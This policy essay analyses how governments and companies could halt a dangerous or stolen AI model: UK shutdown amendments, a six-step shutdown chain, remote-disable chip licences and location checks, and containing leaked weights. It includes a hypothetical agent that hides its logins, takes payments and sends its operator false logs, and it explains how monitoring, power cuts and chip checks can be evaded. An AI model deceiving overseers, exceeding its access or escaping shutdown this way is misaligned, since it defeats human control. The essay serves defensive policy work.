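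The clause made it an offence to break the rules on equipment, exercises and similar preparations, but did not expressly make it an offence to disobey a shutdown order. Ministers could probably have closed this gap by including a duty to obey such orders in the regulations.

The definition of "used or deployed" is a more serious problem for a safeguard against theft. It covered an AI system only if the system was available to a substantial number of people in the United Kingdom or to organisations that provide essential services. A thief who runs a stolen model privately makes it available to neither. Read literally, the clause would have given the minister no power to stop that copy, even if it was running in London and disabling hospitals.

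The same definition would probably have excluded a model that its developer was still testing in private. A better version would cover any AI system running in the data centre, whoever its users are.

### The government's answer

Sobel made his case in a debate on 2 June 2026, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Preparedness for National Emergencies Debate* (2026). He named AI and data centres as one of the two kinds of emergency that call for quick reactions and long-term planning. The other was climate and nature.

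The House of Commons debated his amendment on 16 June, alongside others on subjects from food supply to election security. According to the transcript in Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026), Sobel argued that having data centres in Britain allows the government to regulate them. MPs did not vote on his amendment. They rejected the three amendments that went to a vote, then passed the bill without a formal count, according to Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026). The bill moved to the House of Lords the next day, as UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* shows.

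In the Lords, the Liberal Democrat Tim Clement-Jones proposed similar powers, including one to shut down data centres. ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* reports that he called them a "vital safety net". The government rejected the proposal in September, arguing that blocking a dangerous model inside Britain would do little if people could still use it, or develop something like it, elsewhere, according to Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026), which relays a BBC report.

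This is a good argument about a model that runs in many countries. If an American company serves British users from several continents, closing one data centre near London may only move the work to another. The argument is weaker when the dangerous system is running in Britain and cannot quickly be run elsewhere. Closing the data centre could interrupt an attack for hours or days, which may be long enough for hospitals and electricity companies to repair the flaw the attack exploits.

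Other government amendments to the same bill, listed in UK Parliament's *Third Marshalled List of Amendments to be Moved in Grand Committee* (2026), would let a minister order certain organisations to stop using, or to disable, a supplier's goods, services or facilities if they posed a risk to national security. The order would have to be necessary and proportionate. A minister might use this power to make an electricity company stop using a dangerous AI service, but the service would keep running for everyone else. The minister would normally have to consult the organisation and the supplier first, and allow a reasonable time to comply.

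On 19 October, the government proposed a further amendment to help it understand how AI-related security incidents happen and prevent them from recurring (Telecompaper, *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*). Smith's *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (2026) interprets the amendment as giving ministers broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their products. Inspections might reveal a weakness before a thief exploits it, but they can't stop a model that is already causing harm.

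### Six steps from detection to the electricity grid

Even a minister with clear legal powers depends on other people to carry out an order. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a Brown University study by Colgan, Bradley and colleagues published on 28 October 2026, examined how American authorities could stop an AI system by cutting its electricity. It concluded that neither federal nor state officials could do so both quickly and lawfully.

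The study covers only loss of control within the United States. It leaves out misuse by people because the authorities can still order the owner of a misused system to act. Cutting the power is the last of its six steps because it is the costliest and least precise.

| Step | Who acts | Why it may fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Detect the problem | The developer, or the company using the model | The AI hides its activity, or nobody is watching closely enough. |
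| 2. Disconnect the system voluntarily and cancel its logins | The developer or cloud company | The AI has logins or accounts that nobody knows about. |
| 3. Shut down the model | The developer | Copies are already running on machines the developer doesn't control. |
| 4. Shut down the facility | The data centre's operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised, and a court order takes time. |
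| 5. Force a network disconnection | Internet carriers, exchanges and the building's operator | Officials must reach many private companies, may miss a connection and have unsuitable or untested legal powers. |
| 6. Disconnect the building from the grid | The electricity company, grid operator or government | Backup power keeps the building running, or the AI uses computers abroad. |

The first two steps already look unreliable. Colgan and colleagues cite signs that AI agents in tests may be able to avoid monitoring, and cases where agents have obtained and used logins without their operators' knowledge.

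The authorities would need to consider cutting the power only if the earlier steps had failed. The study gives four possible reasons for failure: the developer refuses to act, the developer can't act, the AI has turned the developer's own logins and monitoring against it, or people can't agree in time that they have lost control. If each had an independent 10 per cent chance, all four would occur together only once in 10,000 cases. But a capable AI could cause several of them by deceiving or threatening the staff, so the real chance of all four could be much higher.

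### An AI agent on leased servers

Colgan and colleagues illustrate the problem with an invented case. A developer licenses the weights of an advanced model to a mid-sized company, which adapts it into an agent for commercial hacking work. The company runs the agent on leased capacity in a colocation data centre, where many businesses keep their servers. The licence limits what the company may build and sell, but gives the developer no means of stopping the agent.

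Over several weeks, the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including hospitals and electricity companies. It creates new logins under the company's genuine billing account, so nobody has a complete list of what it can reach. It also extracts payments disguised as consulting fees and sends the company false logs that show nothing wrong.

Step two fails because nobody knows all of the agent's logins, and step three fails because the developer has no control over it. If the company can't stop the software either, the authorities have to act on the data centre itself. Colgan and colleagues deliberately chose a moderately dangerous system. Officials might quickly set aside legal obstacles in a catastrophe that threatened civilisation, but they would have more reason to respect them in a case like this one.

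The developer could have prevented part of this problem when it sold the licence, by supplying only encrypted weights and keeping control of the key server.

The example also assumes that the agent can't move elsewhere. Colgan and colleagues acknowledge that some agents seem able to move quickly to almost any device. Cutting the power is unlikely to stop an agent that can set itself up on other computers before officials detect it and issue an order.

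### Why officials can't simply cut the power

Before the authorities can cut the power, they have to find the machines. The sites that could run a model are smaller, less visible and more numerous than the data centres where developers train leading models. A large service may also use many sites at once. The Indian Express' *What is a kill switch, and why is it hard to build* (2026) gives this as one reason most experts consider kill switches impractical.

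Backup power may also keep the servers running after the grid connection is cut. Typically, batteries take over immediately and generators follow. Colgan and colleagues cite two recent events in which data centres lost their grid connection and kept running on their own supply.

An operator that refuses to cooperate could therefore gain time. If a building has two days' generator fuel, someone inside who wants to save a one-terabyte model could send it out more than 20 times over a one-gigabit-per-second connection before the generators stopped. The authorities should cut the network before the power, or at least at the same time.

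To turn off the backup supply, someone normally has to enter the building or persuade the staff to do it. Staff willing to stop the generators could turn off the right servers instead, without involving the electricity company. Disconnecting the building from the grid is therefore least effective when the operator refuses to help, which is when the authorities would most want it to work.

This explains an apparent disagreement with RAND's Michael Vermeer, who considers a local cut-off technically trivial. He is right if a technician is standing beside the equipment with permission to shut it down. Colgan and colleagues are concerned with how officials would get that technician to act.

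American law provides no quick way to force a shutdown. Colgan and colleagues consider the courts the realistic route if the companies involved won't act voluntarily, and they call disconnection from the grid "at best a weak backstop". They also criticise current proposals for focusing on who should decide to stop a system and neglecting how to do it.

Sobel's amendment partly avoids that criticism. It would have settled who could give the order and required data centres to install shutdown equipment and practise using it. The regulations could have required a control that turned off the mains and the backup supply together. But the amendment wouldn't have helped officials find a hidden system, and it provided no way to shut down a data centre in another country.

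### Thieves on rented servers

Much of the Brown study also applies to theft, although the study excluded misuse. If a thief copied the weights of a leading model and ran the model on eight rented GPUs in a colocation building, the developer couldn't shut that copy down, so the third step would fail as it does for an escaped agent.

The machines are also hard to find. Eight GPUs look like any small company's equipment, and a thief can rent them through a reseller under a false name. But renting leaves a trail of payments and logins, which investigators could follow if they suspected a particular provider. The watermark that Brown and colleagues tested could then help them prove that the servers held a stolen model.

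If the authorities disconnect a data centre from the grid, backup power keeps all its servers running, including any used by a thief or an escaped agent. The company that rents out the servers can cut off the thief's servers much more precisely, often without sending anyone into the building.

Foreign jurisdiction is an even bigger obstacle when a model is stolen than when it escapes. An escaped agent may happen to run abroad, but a thief can choose a country whose authorities won't cooperate. A government that stole the model and runs it in its own data centre can ignore foreign court orders and guard the building. A thief can also keep a spare copy on a portable drive, which a power cut won't erase.

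The greatest difference is that a thief is a person whom police can arrest. A court can order him to reveal where he keeps other copies, and banks can freeze the money that pays for his servers. None of these measures works on an agent that has escaped its operator's control. Police can also use ordinary warrants to search premises and seize computers, so they depend less on the untested powers that worry Colgan and colleagues.

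But ordering the owner to act is useful only if the authorities can identify and reach them. It works well against a company that misuses a licensed model from a registered office, but badly against an anonymous thief abroad. Stopping such a thief may in practice be as hard as stopping a rogue agent, even though the law treats the two cases differently.

The companies also have different motives. A developer may hesitate to shut down its own profitable service, but it has good reason to want a stolen copy stopped. The landlord loses only one customer, and keeping a known criminal may expose it to legal trouble. Voluntary action is therefore more likely than in the study's example, if someone can show the landlord convincing evidence.

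Shutting down the stolen model may still not end the attack. Thinh Nguyen, a law professor at the University of Florida, points out in *AI ‘kill switch’ could shut internet* that an AI agent also needs a harness, the program that connects a model to its tools and tells it what to do. He estimates that a harness may have only 20 to 30 lines of code and can switch to another company's model if it loses access to the first. The thief would then lose any advantage the stolen model had over the ones anyone can use, but could continue with weaker attacks.

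Cutting the network stops a thief who is using the model to attack other computers. It does little against someone designing a weapon on the same machines, who needs no connection once he has the weights. The authorities then have to turn off or seize the servers.

### Hospitals, banks and other tenants

The earlier steps are preferable partly because they leave other people's computers running. The cloud company can close one account, and the building's staff can unplug one server or rack. Cutting all mains and backup power also shuts down the equipment that a hospital, bank or small business keeps in the next room.

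Britain designated data centres as critical national infrastructure in 2024. In February, MPs examining the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill heard that data centres support everything from email to doctors' appointments (Parallel Parliament, *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Third sitting) Debate*, 2026).

A ransomware attack in June 2024 gives some idea of how a shutdown could harm patients. Criminals made files unusable at Synnovis, which processes blood tests for London hospitals. According to Westminster Brief, Ian Murray, the minister for digital government, told MPs that the attack delayed 11,000 appointments and forced hospitals to suspend blood transfusions. A planned shutdown should do less damage, because it leaves the data intact and staff may have some warning. Without warning, though, hospitals could have just as much trouble on the first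 day.

Backup systems may fail along with the main ones. Most British data centres are in or near London, and the American companies Amazon and Microsoft hold an estimated 70 to 80 per cent of the public cloud market. A hospital that keeps its main system and its backup with the same provider could lose both if an order covered several of that provider's sites. Darren Guccione of the security company Keeper Security told ITPro that organisations should identify which critical processes depend on AI models and prepare a fallback for the most important ones. To prepare for the loss of a data centre, they would also need to know which building each process runs in.

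Such harm might be worth accepting if the shutdown is likely enough to prevent greater damage. Suppose closing a building would cost its tenants £40 million and the attack would otherwise cause £200 million of damage. Considering only money, the shutdown makes sense if it has more than a one-in-five chance of preventing that damage. The chance of success may be much lower if the thief probably has another copy ready elsewhere. Harm to patients is harder to put a price on, so a minister should need stronger evidence when a hospital is among the tenants.

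The value of a last resort also depends on how far the problem has spread. In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) separates incidents in which regaining control would be extremely costly from those in which it would be impossible. When it would be impossible, he recommends investing immediately in resilience to restrict what an AI system can attack. The same reasoning applies to stolen model weights. A costly shutdown may be justified if the only copy is running in one known building, but if criminals in ten countries have the weights, the money would be better spent on protecting hospitals and banks from attack.

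Sobel's amendment let the minister choose between shutting down an AI system and closing the whole data centre, but it did not expressly require the less damaging option. The government's proposed orders about risky suppliers have to be necessary and proportionate. A future shutdown power should include the same test and require officials to find out, where time allows, which other tenants would lose service.

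Data centres could make that choice easier by putting AI servers on separate circuits with their own backup supply. This costs more in a shared building, but it would let staff turn off every AI server in an emergency and leave the hospital's records system running. Ordinary tenants who run AI on their own machines would need to move those machines to the separate circuits too.

If a thief is using a few rented servers, shutting down the whole data centre should rarely be necessary. The hosting company can usually stop his machines while the police look for him and his other copies. A complete shutdown becomes reasonable if the attack threatens more harm than the loss of everything else in the data centre, and either nobody can tell which servers he controls or the hosting company's own systems are compromised.

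## Chips that can be disabled remotely

An on-chip licence is a signed permission that a chip needs to run. The issuer could stop a stolen model by refusing to renew the licence, without having to find the building that houses the chips. This would work even if the thief had a complete, unencrypted copy of the weights, provided they ran it on chips that have the mechanism.

The idea comes mainly from two 2024 studies. CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips*, by Aarne, Fist and Withers, proposed a security module for every high-performance data-centre AI chip. The module would block the chip unless it had up-to-date firmware (the built-in software that runs the hardware) and a current operating licence, if the rules required one. RAND's *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, by Kulp and colleagues, examined a similar licence and a "fixed set", which restricts which other chips a chip can work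 with.

Both teams were thinking mainly of export controls. The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China, and smugglers evade the rules by shipping chips through other countries. A fixed set could prevent a smuggler from joining thousands of chips into a cluster for training. It would do little against someone with stolen weights, who needs only a few chips to run them, and the licence is more useful in that case.

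### How an on-chip licence works

Designs differ, but a typical licence would work as follows:

1. The manufacturer gives each chip its own secret key and a copy of the issuer's public key, which can check the issuer's signatures but can't create them.
2. When the chip needs a licence, it produces a request containing its identity and a new random number.
3. The issuer, which could be the manufacturer or a regulator, looks the chip up in a register. If nobody has reported it stolen or smuggled, the issuer signs a licence containing the chip's identity, the random number and an expiry date.
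4. The security module checks all of these and lets the chip run. The random number prevents the owner from reusing an old licence.
5. The owner repeats the process before the licence expires. If the issuer refuses or doesn't answer, the chip stops or slows down on the expiry date.

The chip doesn't need a permanent internet connection, because its owner could carry the request and the licence on a USB stick. Researchers therefore call the method offline licensing. Disconnecting a stolen chip wouldn't help the thief, because he would still need the next licence.

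The chip must measure time in a way that can't be altered by its owner, who could otherwise keep an old licence valid by setting the clock back. The chip could instead count its operations and stop after a fixed number, though a thief who used it sparingly could then keep it running for longer.

A licence controls the chip, whatever model runs on it, so when someone steals a model's weights, the issuer still has to know which chips the thief is using. If the chips are stolen or smuggled too, the issuer can refuse to renew their licences without knowing where they are. But if the thief rents chips from a cloud company, that company renews their licences as usual. Once investigators found the servers he was renting, closing his account would be quicker than waiting for the licences to expire.

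An issuer could deal with rented chips by making renewal depend on what a chip has been running. CNAS describes ways for users to prove facts about their work, such as how much computing a training run used, without revealing sensitive data. Proving that a model isn't stolen would be harder, because a thief can retrain it or alter its weights. The issuer would need a reliable way to recognise altered copies.

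### How long a licence should last

Suppose a chip receives a 30-day licence and its owner reports it stolen on day 3. The issuer can refuse the next renewal but can't recall the licence already on the chip, so the chip may run for another 27 days. A separate stop command wouldn't help much, since the thief could block it.

If the thief has eight such chips that together generate 1,000 tokens a second, he can collect about 2.3 billion tokens in the 27 days before the chips stop. He could then use those tokens to train a second model that runs on chips without the mechanism.

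Shorter licences reduce this time but require many more renewals. The table assumes 100,000 chips, each renewed only when its licence expires.

| Length of licence | Longest a chip can run after the issuer blocks renewal | Renewals in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 30 days | About 1.2 million |
| 7 days | 7 days | About 5.2 million |
| 1 day | 1 day | 36.5 million |
| 1 minute | 1 minute | About 53 billion |

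If one licence renewal in a million fails by mistake, a group of 100,000 chips would have about one stoppage a year with 30-day licences and about 37 with one-day licences. With one-minute licences, as in the scheme Mark Nitzberg described, it would have more than 50,000 a year. Even one stoppage could interrupt a training run that needs thousands of chips to work together.

A failure at the issuer would be worse. If its servers were down for two days, every chip with a one-day licence would stop. Owners of chips with 30-day licences might not notice if they normally renewed a week early. The time left on a licence protects honest owners from such failures, but it also lets thieves use a stolen chip until the licence expires.

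The issuer could give long licences to chips in an established data centre that accepts inspections, and short ones to chips at greater risk of theft or smuggling. CNAS similarly suggests starting with chips already due for export to places with a high risk of diversion, and adding an early form of the licence to them by firmware update.

### Checking a chip's location by signal delay

The issuer can refuse a smuggled chip only if someone discovers that it is missing. According to ASF and GeoComply's *Leveraging Existing Location Verification Technology to Adapt Export Controls*, smugglers consistently claim that chips are going to a permitted country, often in Southeast Asia, and then send them on to China. GeoComply sells location checks, so it has a commercial interest in their adoption.

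One way to check a chip's location is to time its replies. A trusted server in a known place sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with its secret key and sends it back. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres in a millisecond. If the reply arrives two milliseconds after the server sent the number, the signal travelled at most about 400 kilometres there and back, so the chip must be within about 200 kilometres of the server.

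Suppose an exporter sells a chip to a data centre in Singapore, and a server there checks the chip's location by timing its replies. If smugglers move the chip to Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, each reply will take at least 26 milliseconds. Delaying a reply would only make the chip seem farther away, and the smugglers can't speed up the signal to make it seem nearer.

Congested or indirect connections also delay replies, so an honest owner's chip may appear to have moved. The server should repeat the test and use the fastest result. Even then, the method shows only that a chip is within a certain distance, so it can't reliably establish which side of a nearby border the chip is on. It also needs trusted servers close to where the chips are supposed to be.

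The location test fails if someone extracts the chip's secret key, because they could then run the chip in Shenzhen while a cheap computer in Singapore signs the replies.

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) points out that honest owners could also use location checks to show that their chips haven't gone to prohibited users, which would make it easier to comply with export rules. However, location checks don't detect stolen weights, so a thief who ran a stolen model on properly registered chips in Singapore would pass them.

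### The dispute over Nvidia's H20

At the end of July 2025, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia over "serious security issues" in its H20 chips, which the company had made for the Chinese market to comply with American export rules. According to *Nvidia warns of disaster*, the regulator claimed that American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's chips could be tracked and shut down remotely.

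American experts had proposed such features, and CNAS had written that chips from Nvidia and other leading firms already had many of the necessary components. But those components also have ordinary uses, such as checking that firmware is genuine, and a proposal to build a switch is not evidence that the H20 contains one.

Nvidia denied the accusation. In August its chief security officer, David Reber, repeated the denial in a blog post, according to MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025). In the post, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, Reber also urged American policymakers not to require such features. He argued that a built-in switch would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors", because anyone who found a way to use it could disable the chips. He listed medical scanners, air-traffic radar and self-driving cars among the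 systems that contain Nvidia's GPUs.

Reber's main historical example was the Clipper Chip, which the American government introduced in 1993. It encrypted communications but gave the government a way to decrypt them. Researchers found fundamental flaws in it, and Reber argued that the government's access alone had undermined users' trust. He compared putting a shutdown switch in a GPU to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the customer's parking brake.

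The Clipper Chip is an imperfect comparison. It gave officials access to private communications, whereas an on-chip licence need not reveal anything about the owner's data. Reber also objected to controls that work without the user's knowledge and consent, but the licence CNAS proposed would be public, and CNAS rejected secret monitoring and insecure back doors. The licence would apply mainly to specialised data-centre chips, so most scanners and cars would not need one.

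But Reber's central objection still holds despite these replies. A licence system creates a point of failure that ordinary chips don't have, and a hospital that runs its software in a data centre could lose service if the issuer failed. Openness lets the hospital prepare for such a failure but doesn't remove the risk. The case for a licence is that preventing the misuse of dangerous models is worth this risk, and that engineers can keep the risk small. That case would be stronger if outsiders had tried to break a working system. CNAS itself recommended a public prize for finding flaws in the security features of existing AI chips.

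The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law makes a similar argument about location checks in *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities*, warning that requiring them could compromise the systems that use the chips. Any extra function that responds to outside messages gives hackers another target, and a central record of every advanced chip's location would interest foreign spies. But a flaw in a function that only signs replies should do less damage than a flaw in one that can stop the chip.

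### Tracking software and switch designs

Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence tool can track the company's chips across data centres but cannot disable them. Nvidia announced it in December 2025 and made it generally available in May 2026. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) explains that customers install an open-source program on their servers, which reads data about the chips and sends it to a service run by Nvidia. The tool also uses attestation to confirm that Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips are genuine, but it supports the older Hopper chips without this check.

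On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" outside the United States to use the tool. Neoclouds are companies that specialise in renting out computing power for AI. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that the tool covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs and that Nvidia will also check customers' sites after delivery.

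It is unclear how well the tool can detect a customer who cheats. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the tool uses signal delay, but TecnoAndroid notes that Nvidia hasn't explained exactly how it will verify locations during audits, or when the requirement takes effect. A smuggler could remove the program. Nvidia would know something was wrong when the reports stopped, but it wouldn't know where the chips had gone.

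The new requirement also weakens the distinction Reber drew in Nvidia's 2025 argument between hardware switches and optional software that the user controls. Tracking software is hardly optional for a neocloud whose supplier requires it, although it still can't turn off the neocloud's chips.

Remote shutdown switches for chips exist mainly as published designs. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Minimal Firmware-Based Design* (2024) proposes a basic version that manufacturers could deliver as a firmware update. Existing chips might support it within a year if they have certain fairly common security features. At a minimum, the chip would have to reject altered firmware and block the installation of older versions. Otherwise, its owner could remove the licence check by reinstalling the old firmware.

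Firmware may not withstand a physical attack on a single weak point, such as the circuit that signals to the rest of the chip whether the licence is valid. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) therefore proposes spreading thousands of small security blocks across each chip, with every block checking the licence separately, so that an attacker would have to defeat thousands of checks instead of one. Manufacturers could include these blocks only in new chips.

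In 2024, CNAS estimated that leading firms could make such mechanisms secure enough in 18 months to four years. Chipmakers have little commercial reason to do this, because customers rarely want a product that someone else can disable. CNAS therefore suggested that the government offer access to export markets in return, for example by allowing more sales of chips with approved security features.

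### What the Chip Security Act requires

The Chip Security Act, an American bill, deals with locating chips, not disabling them. Republicans Tom Cotton and Bill Huizenga introduced it in the Senate and the House respectively in May 2025, and Democrat Bill Foster is a co-sponsor. A version dated 28 June 2026 (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would give the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced chips sent to or transferred within foreign countries. The mechanism would have to allow "reliable verification" of whether someone has illegally diverted the chip to a destination of concern.

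Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026), citing MIT Technology Review, reports that companies could comply through signals from the chip, inspections or sworn statements. Signals are the hardest of the three to evade. They are also the cheapest, according to a September study by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group. A sworn statement would offer little protection against an owner willing to lie.

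Chipmakers would also have to tell the government if they suspected that chips had reached prohibited users, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. The government could then investigate, but the chips would keep working.

Supporters of the Chip Security Act cite a limit in the bill in reply to Nvidia. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* quotes a clause from a 2025 version, under which nobody may read the bill as requiring mechanisms that hinder a chip, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". Geofencing would make a chip stop working outside an approved area. The clause contradicts the claim that the Act would force Nvidia to build a switch, but it doesn't forbid a chipmaker from building one voluntarily.

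The chip industry nevertheless opposed the Act. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the Act's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". According to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), Foster later recalled that Nvidia's representatives had privately reacted to the requirements with "yeah, of course we can do this". Nvidia never put this in writing and hasn't confirmed his account, but its decision to require tracking from neoclouds makes the account more plausible.

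The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill on 26 March 2026. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that carrying it out would cost the government about $12 million up to 2031. The Senate then included the measure in its version of the annual defence bill. Pressure to pass it grew in November because of Megaspeed, a Singapore customer of Nvidia under criminal investigation for allegedly smuggling chips to China. Megaspeed says it complies with export law.

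Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that by early December congressional leaders had agreed to put the Act in the final defence bill. She described the requirement as a mechanism for "location tracking or inventory monitoring". Congress still had to pass the bill, but it has passed one every year for half a century, so the Act had a good chance of becoming law. Even then, it would not affect every thief, because it covers only chips sent abroad.

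According to Infobae, Foster plans to go further by introducing a bill in 2027 that would require each advanced processor to have a licence to operate and to verify it before going online. This would amount to a shutdown switch, so supporters could no longer answer Nvidia's objection by saying that the law doesn't require one.

### Chips without the mechanism

Even if Congress required licences, it couldn't add them to most chips already in use. A manufacturer can publish a firmware update, but a thief won't install it. Eight of Nvidia's existing H200 chips have enough memory to hold a one-terabyte model.

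New chips would outnumber the old ones fairly quickly. If the number of AI chips in use doubled every year and every new one had the mechanism, seven-eighths of all chips would have it after three years, assuming nobody retired any old ones. That share might be enough to restrict the training of leading models. The mechanism would be much less effective against theft, because a thief who needed only eight chips could look for old ones.

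Many chips are already beyond the reach of American officials. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* cites estimates that more than a million of Nvidia's less powerful chips have reached China through grey markets since October 2022. It adds that the Chinese technology company Huawei allegedly used front companies to obtain more than two million chips from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. Huawei can sell AI chips without an American shutdown switch, and a Chinese thief could use them.

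CNAS argues that only a few allied countries would have to cooperate to put the mechanism in all the most advanced chips, because together they control the supply chain. This is an advantage, but it may not last. The H20 dispute suggests that foreign governments will distrust chips that Americans can disable, and a compulsory switch would give them another reason to develop their own.

A thief might also use consumer graphics cards, to which CNAS would apply at most limited controls. A one-terabyte model compressed to a quarter of its size would fit on about ten cards with 32 gigabytes of memory each. It would run slowly, but that might not matter to someone designing a weapon.

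### Tampering and theft of the signing key

A thief who has only licensed chips can try to disable the license check. He can work on the hardware in his own building for as long as he likes, and researchers have broken the secure areas of server processors with cheap equipment.

CNAS proposes first making chips tamper-evident, so that any interference leaves permanent marks, and later making them tamper-proof. Marks may deter a data-centre company that expects inspectors, but not a thief in hiding. The thief again benefits from needing so few chips. If a skilled engineer needs a week to defeat the check on each chip, a cluster of 10,000 would take nearly 200 years of work, while eight chips would take two months.

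The most valuable target is the issuer's private signing key. Anyone who stole it could give valid licences to any chip, including those the issuer had refused. The key alone wouldn't let the thief disable other people's chips. That would require blocking licence renewals or taking over the issuer's systems, and owners would have until their licences expired to respond. A stolen key would be more dangerous if the switch worked by command, because the thief could use it to order other people's chips to shut down.

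The issuer can reduce both risks by sharing its authority. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* mentions systems in which several parties must approve a chip's use. Suppose five organisations each have a key and a licence needs signatures from any three. If each key had an independent 1 per cent chance of theft in a year, the chance of losing three in the same year would be about one in 100,000. The chips would also keep running if two organisations were offline or refused to sign. The risks would not be independent if all five used the same software, so they should use different systems and preferably be in different countries.

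Replacing a stolen key would be difficult. The issuer could send out new firmware that rejects the old key, but a thief with forged licences would refuse the update, and his chips would still accept the old key. To limit the damage, each chip could contain several public keys, each valid for one year, so that a stolen key would become useless when its year ended. The issuer would have to keep the private keys for future years offline and separate from one another, or a single break-in could expose them all.

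## Stopping a copy that its developer no longer controls

Most AI chips in use today run without a licence, so a thief with a complete, unencrypted copy of a model can usually run it. Defenders can then look for the thief's machines, make the copy harder to spread, try to stop its agents at the websites they visit, or protect whatever it might attack.

### Why nobody can prove that every copy is gone

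A developer that recovers a stolen drive can't tell from the drive whether another copy exists, because copying a file leaves the original unchanged. Anyone who held the drive also has no way to prove that they didn't keep a copy. Barnett calls the verifiable deletion of model weights an unsolved problem.

Even tamper-proof logs of every copy made during training wouldn't prove that no other copy exists, because someone could have recovered the weights through a side-channel attack that the logs didn't record. Barnett mainly considers governments that agree to give up a dangerous model and want to check on each other. A developer that secretly wanted to keep its model would be in the best position to cheat.

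The same problem undermines any bargain with a thief. If a gang demands $50 million to delete a stolen model, the developer can't check that the gang has deleted it, and the gang can repeat the demand a year later. An engineer who surrenders his drives in a plea deal can't prove that he kept no other copy either, but a prosecutor can threaten him with a longer sentence if one appears.

Destroying the key to an encrypted copy only partly solves this. The developer would then have to prove that nobody had kept the key, and a key is even easier to hide than a terabyte of weights.

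Finding the machines running a stolen model is hard because so few are needed. A country with a million AI chips has enough for at most 100 clusters of 10,000, the lower of Barnett's two figures for training a leading model, but enough for 125,000 clusters of eight, any of which might run a stolen one. Most of the world's AI computing power is in relatively few large data centres, which helps inspectors look for a secret training run but helps much less against a thief who needs only a few of the remaining chips.

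Barnett writes that containing a dangerous model that already exists would require governments to monitor inference as well as training. They could look for prohibited uses, such as developing biological weapons, or check that chips run only approved models. Either way, they would have to supervise even small clusters, which he thinks may be prohibitively difficult.

### A private leak and a public release

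If only a few people have the weights, the authorities may still be able to keep the weights from spreading further. A company or state that steals a model to gain an advantage also has a reason not to share it, since sharing would give away some of that advantage. But a gang whose ransom demand has failed has less reason to keep the model secret, and may publish it to make its next threat more convincing.

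A limited release can quickly become public. In 2023 Meta offered its language model LLaMA to researchers who applied for access. One week after Meta began taking requests, someone posted a downloadable copy on the forum 4chan, according to *Meta ai language model llama leak online misuse*. The copy was a torrent, which lets people who download a file pass pieces of it to others, so deleting the original post doesn't stop the sharing. If everyone with the file gave it to one new person a day, a single copy would become 128 in a week and more than 16,000 in two weeks.

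One advantage of publication over secret theft is that defenders get the model too. Hugging Face used open-weight models to investigate the attack by OpenAI's agents because the safeguards on Claude Opus and Fable misclassified its work as an attempted attack, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. In July 2026, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, argued in a letter that defenders need models comparable to those attackers use.

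This argument is reasonable for hacking, where a defender can use the model to find and repair the same flaws an attacker would exploit. It is much weaker for weapons design, because access to the model doesn't give anyone a defence against the weapon. Even for hacking, publishing the model gives it to many criminals who could never have stolen it.

### Emergency measures for finding and containing a copy

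*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* lists measures that governments could use to halt dangerous AI work and rates how ready the technology is. "High" means that no technical obstacle remains, "medium" means that the measure still needs significant effort, and "low" means that it has no working prototype. The ratings are preliminary and don't account for whether governments would agree to the measures. The table gives some of the ratings, along with each measure's likely use against a thief.

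| Measure | Readiness in 2025 | Use against someone with stolen weights |
|---|---|---|
| Track chip shipments through manufacturers and distributors | High | Gives investigators a list of buyers, but misses smuggled chips |
| Inspect data centres periodically | High | Finds undeclared chips, but not necessarily a stolen model on declared ones |
| Monitor or restrict chips at the data centre | High | Can stop rented servers once the operator knows which ones to stop |
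| Move AI chips into declared data centres | Medium | Forces more thieves to rent from a company that can cut them off |
| Build location checks into chips | Low | Helps find missing chips |
| Control consumer hardware | Low | Could reach a compressed model running on graphics cards |
| Make models that run only on particular hardware | Low | Makes a stolen copy hard to use elsewhere |

The measures that are ready work best at large, known sites. Those that might work against a thief with a few chips in his own building are mostly rated low. Location checks appear to have advanced since 2025, judging by Nvidia's tracking software, but a thief could remove that software.

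Barnett suggests that governments restrict the sale of AI chips directly to small buyers and encourage those buyers to use cloud services instead. More thieves would then have to rent chips to run a stolen model, and a cloud company could close their accounts. The policy would also affect hospitals that prefer to keep patients' data on their own machines, and it would give the largest cloud companies even more control over who can use AI.

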